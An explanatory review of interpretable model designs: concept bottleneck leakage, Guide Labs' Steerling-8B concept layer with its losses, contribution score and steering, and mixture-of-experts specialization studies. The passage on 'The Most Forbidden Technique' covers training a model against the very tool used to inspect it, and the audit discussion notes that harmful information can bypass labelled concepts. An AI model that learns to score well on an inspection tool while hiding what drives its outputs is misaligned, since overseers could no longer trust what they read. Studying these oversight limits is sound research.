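| Concepts corrected | Label-free bottleneck | Hard bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| 10 | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| 50 | 77.8% | 89.3% |

The "true" values come from CLIP and contain mistakes, but both models received values from the same source, so these mistakes alone can't explain why one model got worse and the other got better.

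Park's own model also uses hard concepts, but correcting one concept updates its estimates of related ones. On CUB, five corrections raised its accuracy from 72% to 96.9%, while an ordinary hard bottleneck reached 76.8%. Corrections help more on CUB than they would elsewhere, because its labels describe the species and not the individual photograph, so each correction also reveals information about the answer.

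A large side channel causes a different failure, in which the concepts lose most of their influence on the answer. When Marcou and colleagues increased theirs from 20 units to 500, correcting concepts hardly changed the accuracy, even though the concept units were still accurate. They restored the concepts' influence by adding a loss term that trains the model to answer well after corrections. With this term and the smaller channel, correcting all the concepts raised accuracy on the 22-concept bird data from 68.2% to over 90%, which is higher than the true concepts alone allow.

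### The case for tolerating leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model that can't tell whether an animal has scales will struggle to recognize reptiles. People rarely accept a large loss of accuracy, so the missing information has to reach the answer another way. Designers should let it through without breaking the concepts.

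He calls leakage *benign* when it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the extra part of the representation to hold all the information in the input that is relevant to the answer but missing from the concepts. Localization requires the useful information about each concept to stay in the part that a person changes when correcting that concept. To encourage both, he adds an *intervention loss*, the task loss computed after setting every concept to its true value. Marcou and colleagues based their extra term on this loss.

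His main example is a bird classifier with 22 concepts and a side channel of 500 units. It classified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a strict bottleneck, and predicted the concepts about as well. He also compared the two models' five strongest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about the same overlap as between two strict bottlenecks that differ only in their random starting point. Without the intervention loss, the overlap was 2.0.

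This is good evidence that a leaky model can be accurate and still respond to corrections, but weaker evidence that it is as interpretable as a strict one. The five strongest weights reveal little about the combined effect of 500 unnamed units, and those units must matter a great deal if they help raise accuracy by 26 points. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. But a strict model's answer follows entirely from its listed concepts, even when the list is too short to get the answer right. Someone who wants accurate predictions and a way to give hints has good reason to prefer the leaky model, unless they need to rule out a hidden reason for a prediction, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an x-ray.

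*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections. It constructs cases in which localization holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly, yet correcting a concept raises the average error by an arbitrarily large amount. Correcting a concept leaves the side channel unchanged, which can produce a combination that was absent from training. For example, a model might learn to predict a gull from a wrong "black wings" score together with a side-channel signal for "strong backlight". Correcting only the wing score removes half of the pattern the model uses to identify the gull.

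Because the proof shows only what is possible, they also trained models on CUB with 80 different lists of 50 concepts. With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the average result. But people would rarely check all 50, and in 91.2% of the random correction orders, the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. Adding a further loss term that penalizes any single correction that makes the answer worse cut this to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

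Those percentages include even tiny setbacks. The worst rise in task loss along an order averaged 0.0054 with the intervention loss and 0.0004 with both terms, so most of the harm was small. But the harm grew as the concept lists became less complete, and Espinosa Zarlenga recommends leakage when the lists are incomplete.

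## Steerling-8B: a concept layer in an eight-billion-parameter language model

Bottleneck classifiers rarely have a complete list of concepts, even for birds or clothes. A language model has to predict text on any subject, down to the next comma, so no list could cover everything it needs. Guide Labs, an interpretability company, built a concept layer for one anyway. Its model, Steerling-8B, came out in February 2026 and has eight billion parameters, roughly 300 times as many as the network Koh and colleagues used for birds. The concept layer has about 33,000 labelled concepts, about 100,000 that the network discovers during training, and a residual that holds whatever is left over. (This residual is a single vector, not the residual stream.)

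*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the model. Steerling is a diffusion language model, so it learns by filling in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in one at a time, beginning with the one it predicts with the most confidence.

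### Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens

Nobody could label that much text by hand, so Guide Labs automated the job. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with free-form descriptions, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. The researchers grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had the language model name the remaining groups, and then merged near-duplicates. They then trained a smaller network to assign the resulting labels to about 11 billion passages.

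The final list has 33,732 labels. Nearly all describe subject matter, such as tenancy law. About 80 describe tone, 38 cover references to demographic groups, and only eight concern what Guide Labs calls alignment-relevant content, which an overseer would probably most want to see.

The concept names are mostly sensible. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people saw the words most associated with each concept and rated how well various names fitted them. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The labels on individual passages, which Steerling's training treats as correct, are less accurate. A language model rated the labels on passages held back from training at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present and 2 that it is only tangential.

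### Three parts that add up to the hidden state

In an ordinary transformer, the last layer produces a vector h, the hidden state, for each position. The output layer turns h into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling adds a concept layer between the two:

1. One small network, the labelled head, gives each labelled concept i an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1.
2. Another, the discovered head, gives each discovered concept j an activation uⱼ, also between 0 and 1.
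3. Every concept has a learned vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ. The layer multiplies each vector by its activation and adds up the results, which gives k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ for the labelled concepts and û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ for the discovered ones.
4. The residual is whatever these two sums miss: ε = h − k̂ − û.
5. The output layer receives h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the logit for a token y splits into three terms, where W_y is the output layer's vector for that token:

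logit(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

The labelled term splits further into one number per concept, kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y), so someone inspecting the model can list the concepts that raised or lowered a word's score. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts contribute at each position.

### What each loss trains

Pretraining combines four losses. In the table, the backbone is the transformer below the concept layer.

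| Loss | What it penalizes | What it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | Wrong predictions for masked tokens | Backbone, concept layer and output layer |
| Concept | Activations that disagree with the passage's labels | Labelled head and backbone |
| Reconstruction | A gap between û and what the true labelled concepts leave unexplained | Discovered head only |
| Independence | Linear overlap between k̂ and û | Discovered head only |

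The concept loss has to cope with labels that apply to a whole passage and don't say which token expresses the concept. It therefore uses the probability that the concept appears at least once:

k(passage) = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

If a concept has activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at three masked tokens, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. One strongly activated token is enough to satisfy the label.

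The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between û and the target h − k̂ₜᵣᵤₑ, where k̂ₜᵣᵤₑ is the sum of the vectors for the passage's true labels. The independence loss measures how strongly k̂ and û vary together across a batch, and training lowers it by changing û. Gradients from these losses don't reach the backbone during pretraining, so the losses improve how the discovered head represents the hidden state without changing how the model computes that state.

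Training also uses *teacher forcing*, which means replacing a predicted value with the true one. At first, the layer always uses the true labelled concepts in place of its own predictions. By the end of pretraining it does so half the time, and a later stage reduces this to zero. Teacher forcing is meant to keep the language-modelling loss from causing leakage. Discovered concepts have no true values, so the layer substitutes the reconstruction target. If it makes both substitutions at once, the two parts already add up to the full hidden state, because k̂ₜᵣᵤₑ + (h − k̂ₜᵣᵤₑ) = h.

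### Does the layer constrain the model or describe it?

The same thing happens in the finished model without any teacher forcing. Putting the definition of the residual into the final sum gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4) and the only concept has the vector (1, 0). An activation of 0.5 leaves a residual of (2.5, 4), and an activation of 0.9 leaves (2.1, 4). The output layer receives (3, 4) in both cases, so the prediction would not change even if the activation were completely wrong.

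So unless someone edits a concept, Steerling's output layer receives exactly what it would receive without the concept layer. The residual can carry all the information around the concepts. Madsen and colleagues correctly describe the split into concepts as exact, but a split into random vectors with random activations would also be exact, because the residual corrects any error.

The constraint has to come from training. The most direct pressure is dropout, which sets a random 10% of the residual to zero during pretraining and 30% later. The sum then no longer equals h, so the loss rises if the model was relying on the missing part. Teacher forcing can have a similar effect when it replaces only the labelled part. The concept loss also trains the backbone to produce hidden states from which the labelled head can detect each concept, but the model's prediction need not depend on that information.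 Madsen and colleagues make the same criticism of *probes*, classifiers trained to detect concepts in a finished model's activations.

Removing the residual would turn the layer into a hard constraint. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described a version whose output layer received only k̂ + û. They reported that its benchmark accuracy almost matched that of ordinary models at each of three sizes.

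In a later, less favourable ablation, Madsen and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters with and without the residual. Without it, every prediction had to go through the concept vectors, but the models were so much less capable that they kept the residual.

The gap may arise partly because the discovered part is small. To save memory, Guide Labs builds all the discovered vectors from 256 shared directions, while the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions. Without a residual, everything outside those 256 directions would have to come from the labelled concepts, most of which are topics.

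Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, reports a better result from a different test, in which removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the ablation because dropout had already trained the finished model to work when parts of the residual were missing. The test is the best evidence that the concept vectors carry much of what the model needs, but it left all the discovered concepts in place.

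### How much the labelled concepts contribute

Guide Labs measures reliance on the concept layer with a score called *concept contribution*, averaged over many predictions:

contribution = (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

Suppose the labelled concepts add 2 to a logit, the discovered concepts add 5 and the residual adds 1. The two kinds of concept together contribute 7/8, or 0.875, almost the same as the 0.876 that Madsen and colleagues measured for Steerling. The labelled concepts supply only 2 of the 8, or 25%. The combined contribution would still be 0.875 if they supplied all of the 7 that comes from concepts, or none of it.

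The absolute values can also mislead when terms cancel. If the labelled concepts add 4, the discovered concepts subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the contribution is 8/9, even though the two concept terms sum to zero and the whole logit comes from the residual.

The published figures, over 84% in the announcement and 0.876 in the later paper, combine labelled and discovered concepts. Neither sets a lower limit on the labelled share. The model already computes the labelled and discovered terms for every token, so reporting them separately would take little extra work.

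The labelled share may be modest because true labels apply to whole passages of around 150 tokens or more. This makes k̂ₜᵣᵤₑ the same at every token in a passage. It can make legal vocabulary more likely throughout a passage about tenancy, but it can't determine where the word "the" belongs. The labelled head's predictions can vary from token to token, but its labels contain no information about how they should vary within a passage.

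The discovered concepts look better suited to that work. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spellings, spelled-out numbers, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. Each concept's name was chosen to fit the tokens its vector promotes most strongly. On a coherence score computed from the model's representations, discovered concepts mostly fell between 0.20 and 0.30, and labelled ones between 0.35 and 0.45, but a language model rated the two groups about equally clear.

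Interpreting the discovered concepts is therefore much like analysing an ordinary model after training, though their vectors are part of the model itself rather than of a stand-in such as a sparse autoencoder. The main advantage of a concept bottleneck is that people choose the concepts' meanings in advance. If the discovered concepts account for most of each prediction, that advantage applies to only a small part of it.

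### Is the cost small and fixed?

Madsen and colleagues measured the effect of the concept layer by comparing four families of models. One was an ordinary autoregressive family, which predicts the next token, and another was an ordinary diffusion family. The other two added the concept layer to these designs. The backbones ranged from about 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters.

For each family, they chose four compute budgets, trained several model sizes at each budget, and estimated the lowest loss that the budget could buy. They then fitted a curve:

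L(C) = a · C^α

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and α is the loss exponent. A more negative exponent means the loss falls faster as compute grows. The last column, from a separate fit, estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

| Family | Loss exponent | 90% interval | Estimated minimum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.062 to −0.058 | 1.86 |
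| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | −0.072 to −0.067 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.057 to −0.049 | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | −0.075 to −0.069 | 1.94 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer shifts the exponents by a "small, fixed" amount for each type of backbone. The fit can't show that the shift is fixed, because it produces only one exponent per family, so the difference between two exponents is a single number whatever the data look like.

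The exponent is 17% steeper with concepts in the autoregressive pair and 36% steeper in the diffusion pair, and the intervals within each pair don't overlap. The exponents would be equal if concepts raised the loss by the same percentage at every level of compute. Instead, with each tenfold increase in compute, the loss of the concept models falls relative to that of the ordinary ones by about 2% in the autoregressive pair and 4% in the diffusion pair.

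Taken literally, this would mean that models with the concept layer eventually overtake models without it, which is better than a fixed penalty. Madsen and colleagues offer a more likely explanation. The list of concepts has the same length at every model size, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 4% at eight billion parameters. This raises the loss in the smallest models and makes the curve look steeper. The explanation is convincing, but it also means that the exponents are of little use for estimating how much the concept layer harms performance in a large model. The estimated minimum losses don't help either, because their intervals are very wide. For the diffusion model with concepts, the interval runs from about 0.14 to 2.47.

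The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude that Madsen and colleagues describe. Its target budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest of those budgets.

They did use the small models to forecast Steerling's loss. Extending the curve in the formula above to Steerling's budget gave about 2.25. A more flexible fit, with separate terms for parameters and data, gave 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, worse than both forecasts, though the second was fairly close for such a long extrapolation. A good forecast shows that the loss of concept models is predictable, but measuring how much the concept layer worsens the loss at that size would require a matched control.

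Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size from other developers, including Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B, average between 48.2% and 67.3%, after training with 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling. Those models also had different training data, so the differences in scores could have several causes.

The evidence supports the weaker claim that the concept layer's performance penalty did not grow over the range where matched controls exist. This result would matter more if the layer were a strict bottleneck. Because the layer passes the full hidden state to the output, it is less likely to reduce performance, and removing this bypass made the model less capable.

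### Forecasting readability

Madsen and colleagues used the same small models to forecast four measures of interpretability: the concept loss, the independence loss, the contribution score and *alignment*. Alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a labelled concept's vector promotes most strongly match the concept's name.

All four measures improved with compute in both families with concepts. The table shows two sets of forecasts for the 8B model, one based only on total compute and the other on parameter count and training tokens separately. R² is the share of the variation among the small models that the fit explains.

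| Measure | Better if | Forecast from compute (R²) | Forecast from parameters and tokens (R²) | 8B result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 (0.65) | 0.002 (0.89) | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.157 (0.75) | 0.624 (0.94) | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 (0.50) | 0.844 (0.88) | 0.876 |
| Alignment | Higher | 3.870 (0.64) | 3.967 (0.93) | 3.770 |

The forecasts for contribution and alignment are close to the 8B results. Madsen and colleagues say the model beat its forecast for the independence loss, but this is true only for the fit that uses compute alone. The other fit explains the small models much better, and the 8B model's loss is about two and a half times as high as that fit predicts.

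The concept loss is hard to judge at this precision because it averages over all 33,732 labels, of which a typical passage has only about eight. Even a head that gave every concept the same probability (8 in 33,732) regardless of the text would have a loss of about 0.0022. The announcement reports a more useful figure. Given one passage with a concept and one without, Steerling scores the passage with the concept higher 96.2% of the time.

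Improvement on these measures is also less surprising because training directly lowers the concept and independence losses, and the reconstruction loss and dropout both push contribution up. The rise in alignment is the most interesting of the four because only alignment had no loss of its own in the small models. The scaling study links this rise mainly to the number of training tokens, but during Steerling's own pretraining, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell to 3.73.

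### What changed after pretraining

The independence loss also got worse late in pretraining, rising to about 2.7 in the final third. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to two overlapping schedules. The share of masked tokens had risen towards 80%, leaving the model little context, while reduced teacher forcing made it more dependent on its own concept predictions. The problem had not appeared in their smaller test runs.

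They addressed it in *mid-training*, a further 150 billion tokens of training with more mathematics and code and a more even mix of masking levels. They also raised the dropout on the residual and added a second independence term, which penalizes overlap between the residual and the labelled concepts. A final stage, *post-training*, taught the model to follow instructions.

| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After post-training |
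|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment | 3.730 | 3.770 | 3.810 |

Mid-training improved three of the measures slightly and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 17 percentage points. Post-training then nearly doubled the independence loss, although it used the same interpretability losses as mid-training, except those for steering. Madsen and colleagues suspect that concepts work differently in a conversation, where a question and its answer may have little in common, but they haven't confirmed this. The question-answering version, the one most people would use, therefore has the most overlap between its labelled and discovered concepts.

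### Steering through the concept layer

A person can also use the concepts to change what Steerling writes. To promote a concept, the software adds a scaled copy of its vector to the hidden state at every masked position, from a chosen layer of the backbone onwards. To suppress one, it pushes in the opposite direction and lowers the logits of only the tokens that the concept makes more likely, because simple subtraction also promotes unrelated words. For example, using simple subtraction to suppress a concept for academic publishing made "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely.

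In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested steering on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A language model scored how strongly the generated text expressed the concept and how well it read. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the average quality score from 1.633 to 1.371, a 16% drop.

Madsen and colleagues later ran a test on 72 concepts. For comparison, they also tried putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. Both scores run from 0 to 2, and their harmonic mean is low if either is low.

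| Model and method | Concept score | Quality score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but produced much worse text. Even after mid-training, steering's combined score only about matched that of prompting on the earlier model.

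Steering the pretrained model also failed for roughly a third of the less common concepts, which never activated however strongly the researchers injected their vectors. This is possible because the labelled head that detects a concept and the vector that represents it are separate sets of weights, and pretraining never required the head to respond to an added vector.

Mid-training therefore included four short phases that taught the model this response. In these phases, the software injected a concept's vector at tokens that express the concept. One loss rewarded the labelled head for detecting the concept, and another rewarded the output layer for favouring words associated with it. In a matched comparison over 10 billion tokens, adding these phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189 and hardly changed the benchmark scores.

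Such control is useful, but it is weak evidence that the concepts influence ordinary predictions. A training loss rewarded the model for responding to injected vectors, so it could respond to one even if the concept had little influence on text generated without steering.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes auditing a harmful output by finding the concepts behind it, then suppressing those concepts. One of its examples is a request for instructions to make explosives. Suppression may well stop a particular output, but the audit is less reliable because the same information may also reach the output through discovered concepts or the residual, where it has no label chosen in advance.

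### The objection to training on concept labels

A post on the forum LessWrong with the same title as the announcement, *Steerling-8B*, argues that the concept loss could make the model look interpretable without the concepts determining its outputs. It calls the loss an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model against the tool that people use to inspect it. Such training can teach the model to score well on the tool without changing the behaviour that the tool was meant to reveal.

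Guide Labs responds that the concepts are part of the computation because the output layer uses their vectors directly. Anyone can therefore calculate how much a concept adds to a logit and predict the effect of changing that term. Guide Labs also cites the contribution score and the test without the residual as evidence that predictions mostly go through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues don't claim to explain every neuron, and they accept that a concept called "sports" might carry hidden information about gender. Its name would then be misleading even though its calculated effect would be correct.

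The answer is correct about edits, because changing a concept's term while holding the other two terms fixed changes the logits by exactly the predicted amount. It is less convincing about unedited predictions, where any change in an activation produces an equal and opposite change in the residual. For unedited predictions, the answer depends on the test without the residual, which doesn't separate labelled concepts from discovered ones.

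The comparison with the forbidden technique is somewhat unfair, though. The concept loss trains Steerling to recognize what a passage is about, as labeled by another network. It doesn't penalize the model for revealing a plan or motive, so it creates little pressure to hide one. The more ordinary risk is that an overseer will mistake a list of a text's topics for the reasons the model wrote it.

A shuffled-label test on a small Steerling would help settle the question. If shuffling hardly changed the language-modelling loss and the contribution score, the labelled concepts would be describing the text but doing little to produce it. Removing only k̂ from the finished model, with û and the residual unchanged, would take even less compute because it needs no training. It would also show directly how much the predictions depend on the concepts that people named.

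## Mixture-of-experts models: what the experts specialize in

Guide Labs added its concept layer so that people could read it. Mixture-of-experts models also have separate parts, but developers build them mainly to save computation. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called *experts*, and a *router* that picks a few of them for each token. The model can store information in all of its parameters while using only 2 to 15% of them on any one token (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, *RouterInterp*, 2026).

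Many of the largest language models use a mixture-of-experts design, and some now have trillions of parameters. This makes the design the largest test so far of whether separate parts of a network take on separate functions. The studies below cover smaller models, mostly open ones with 7 to 35 billion parameters.

### How the router chooses

For a token with vector x, an ordinary router works as follows:

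1. It multiplies x by a learned matrix, which gives each expert a score.
2. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ that add up to 1.
3. The router selects the k experts with the highest probabilities.
4. The selected experts process x, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the probabilities: y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x).

With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the output is 0.64 · E₁(x) + 0.24 · E₂(x), and the other two experts don't run. Some models also have *shared experts*, which process every token.

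An expert that doesn't run gets no training signal from that token. The experts that the router happens to prefer early on improve, so it picks them more often, and the others stay undertrained, much like dead capsules. Developers prevent this with a *load-balancing loss*:

L = n · Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that the router sends to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert. Suppose each token goes to one of four experts. If the router uses all four equally, the loss is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If it sends every token to the same expert with a probability of 1, the loss is 4.

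The limit of k experts per token is a hard constraint, but neither loss rewards an expert for keeping to one subject. Researchers have still hoped that experts would specialize by subject, such as medicine or mathematics. A person could then see what kind of knowledge the model was using, or switch one kind off.

In 2024, the developers of Mixtral, an early open mixture-of-experts model, looked for a link between a text's topic and the experts that processed it, and found no obvious one. Lasy and colleagues repeated the test on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources such as GitHub and PubMed. They divided each source's share of an expert's tokens by that source's share of all tokens, so a value above 1 means the source is overrepresented in that expert. If each source had its own experts, most values would be near 0 and a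 few would be very high. GitHub or arXiv was heavily overrepresented in some experts, but most values were close to 1.

### A "standing committee"

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that models rely on the same few experts whatever the subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of the multiple-choice test MMLU into nine domains and averaged the router's probabilities within each. Their candidates for a layer's "standing committee" were the experts that ranked in the top k for more than 80% of the domains. They kept those that no other candidate beat on both average rank and consistency.

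| Model | Total parameters | Routed experts per layer (used per token) | Committee's share of routing weight, lowest layer | Highest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7 billion | 64 (8) | 14.5% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16 billion | 64 (6) | 20.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 128 (8) | 14.2% | 67.0% |

Wang, Xu and colleagues emphasize committees of two to five experts with up to 70.5% of the weight, but these committees come from nine selected layers. In seven of OLMoE's 16 layers, the committee has only one expert.

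The 70.5% is also less extreme than it looks, because DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses six routed experts per token. If the router picked the same six for every question and weighted them equally, any four would hold 67% of the weight. It is more informative that the choice of experts changed little between subjects. When the researchers compared the top experts for two domains, on average about 87% of the experts on either list were on both.

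Part of this similarity may come from where they measured. By default, they recorded the router's probabilities only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same word, such as "Answer:", so a router that responds to the word itself would pick the same experts for law and chemistry.

To check that the result didn't depend on MMLU, they also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, and again found small committees common to all the language groups. But in six of the 14 layers they list for web text, the committee shares no members with the MMLU committee for the same layer. The real overlap may be larger, because their selection rule drops some widely used experts. Still, a committee whose membership depends on the kind of text isn't quite the "domain-invariant" core they describe.

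They also removed the committee from one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, this cut the share of correct MMLU answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. It did worse than random guessing among four options even on the questions it answered, so the removal must have disrupted more than its knowledge of the subjects. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare this with removing other experts. Without that control, the test shows that these experts matter, but not that they matter more than others that the router uses as often.

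### Several unrelated topics in one expert

Lasy and colleagues propose that each expert specializes in several unrelated topics. They call this *superposed specialisation*, by analogy with superposition in neurons. A typical layer has between 8 and 128 experts, but text contains far more narrow topics, so every expert has to handle several. They wanted to know whether the topics handled by one expert are related.

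To test whether each expert has a single subject, researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations into features. For each expert, they picked the 20 features that most increased the router's tendency to choose it. They then generated a description of each feature and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject should have all 20 features in one cluster, while 20 features assigned at random would fall into about 16.6 clusters on average. Each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a late layer of OLMoE.

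Requiring a specialist to stay within one cluster is a strict standard. Lasy and colleagues describe medicine as a group of narrower topics, such as anatomy and diseases, which could easily fall into several of 50 clusters. The averages are also well below the random level, so the experts are somewhat coherent. The individual examples are harder to reconcile with a division by subject, since one expert responds to both preprocessor directives in C code and herbs and spices, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

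They suggest two reasons why training might produce such combinations. First, herbs and C code rarely appear in the same text, so an expert can handle both without interference, just as a neuron can represent two features that are rarely active together. Second, a batch of only a few documents covers only a few subjects, but the load-balancing loss is still lower when the router uses every expert. The router can lower this loss by spreading each subject over many experts.

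If an expert has several topics, a useful description should list them. RouterInterp gives a language model examples of 45 features per expert, both when the router chose the expert and when it didn't, and asks it to write one description of the expert. A second language model uses that description to predict whether the expert was active in new passages. The F1 score is high only if the second model identifies most of the passages where the expert was active and makes few false positive predictions.

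| Basis of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that most often go to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert adds most to the residual stream | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Always predicting "active" would score 0.26, so RouterInterp clearly captures something about the routing, but it is still a rough guide. In a version for gpt-oss-20b that scored about as well, the descriptions missed about a third of the active passages, and just over half the passages they flagged were false alarms.

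### Where the studies disagree

The method in the middle row of the table comes from Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), who reach a much more optimistic conclusion in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They argue that a whole expert can serve as a readable unit because it carries out a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. According to Lasy and colleagues, *The Expert Strikes Back* reports F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts.

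The two groups used different tests. Herbst and colleagues chose from the passages where an expert was most active, and half of their test passages were positive, so always answering "active" would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used a wider range of passages, 15% of them positive. The wider test is needed to learn what an expert does in general, because an expert could have one clear task when it contributes most and many others the rest of the time. Testing an expert only where it is most active can miss those other tasks, and the SoLU ratings had the same weakness.

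Herbst and colleagues also compared neurons in 12 models by measuring how well a single neuron could detect each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a type of code. Neurons in experts did consistently better than those in ordinary models, and the advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts per token. But for each concept, the researchers picked the best expert in the whole model and tested it only on tokens that the router had sent to it. OLMoE has 64 experts to choose from in each layer, compared with a single network in an ordinary model, and its router has already partly sorted the tokens. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the wider search.

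An expert can cover unrelated topics even if its neurons are more specialized. For example, the same expert could contain one neuron that responds only to C directives and another that responds only to herbs.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, look for specialization inside the experts, and believe this can settle the debate. They studied six models with up to 35 billion parameters, using texts that covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output:

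importance = √(Σₜ (p(t) · a(t))²) · |w|

Here p(t) is the weight that the router gives the neuron's expert at token t, a(t) is the neuron's activation, and |w| is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the output. They then took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each type of text. Two samples of the same type shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24% for samples of different types and about 6% expected for random sets.

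Neurons therefore do specialize by domain, and the specialized neurons are spread unevenly across experts. For a typical domain, between 13 and 23% of the experts held 66 to 83% of the neurons that were important for that domain alone. The router also chose these experts more often for new text from the domain. But the same experts contained neurons for other domains, so an expert can be chosen more often for one domain without being exclusive to it. This explains how one study can find experts that are chosen more often for medical text while another finds no clean division of experts by domain.

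The importance score includes the router's weight, which alone would create some of this pattern. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often the router used each expert, the pattern weakened but remained in all six models.

They also found that, on the same subject, the neurons important for multiple-choice questions overlapped by only 35%, on average, with those important for generated text. A committee that Wang, Xu and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions may therefore be a poor guide to how the model writes an essay on the same subject.

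Their results for training suggest another limit on expert-level descriptions, because an expert can keep its importance while training changes which of its neurons matter most. In OLMoE, the ranking of experts by importance hardly changed from one saved checkpoint to the next, with a median correlation of 0.99. The ranking of neurons changed more, with a correlation of 0.94, and these changes accumulated, so the correlation between the first and last checkpoints of pretraining was only 0.34.

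The studies still disagree about whether a person can treat an expert as one unit. The evidence that experts are mixed is stronger, because it covers a wider range of tokens than just those in the most active passages or the last word of a prompt.

### EMO: one pool of experts per document

Designers can't easily change which topics appear together in text, but they can change the load-balancing loss and the routing rules. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) changed both because they wanted users to be able to run a small group of experts for one subject without the other experts.

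Their method relies on documents usually keeping to one subject. During training, the router chooses a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. Nobody labels the subjects, and the only extra information is where each document begins and ends.

The pool D consists of the d experts with the highest average probability over the document's T tokens:

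D = Top-d of (1/T) Σₜ pₜ

The router then sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and selects the top k experts as usual. The table shows a three-token document in a model with four experts.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
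| Token 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
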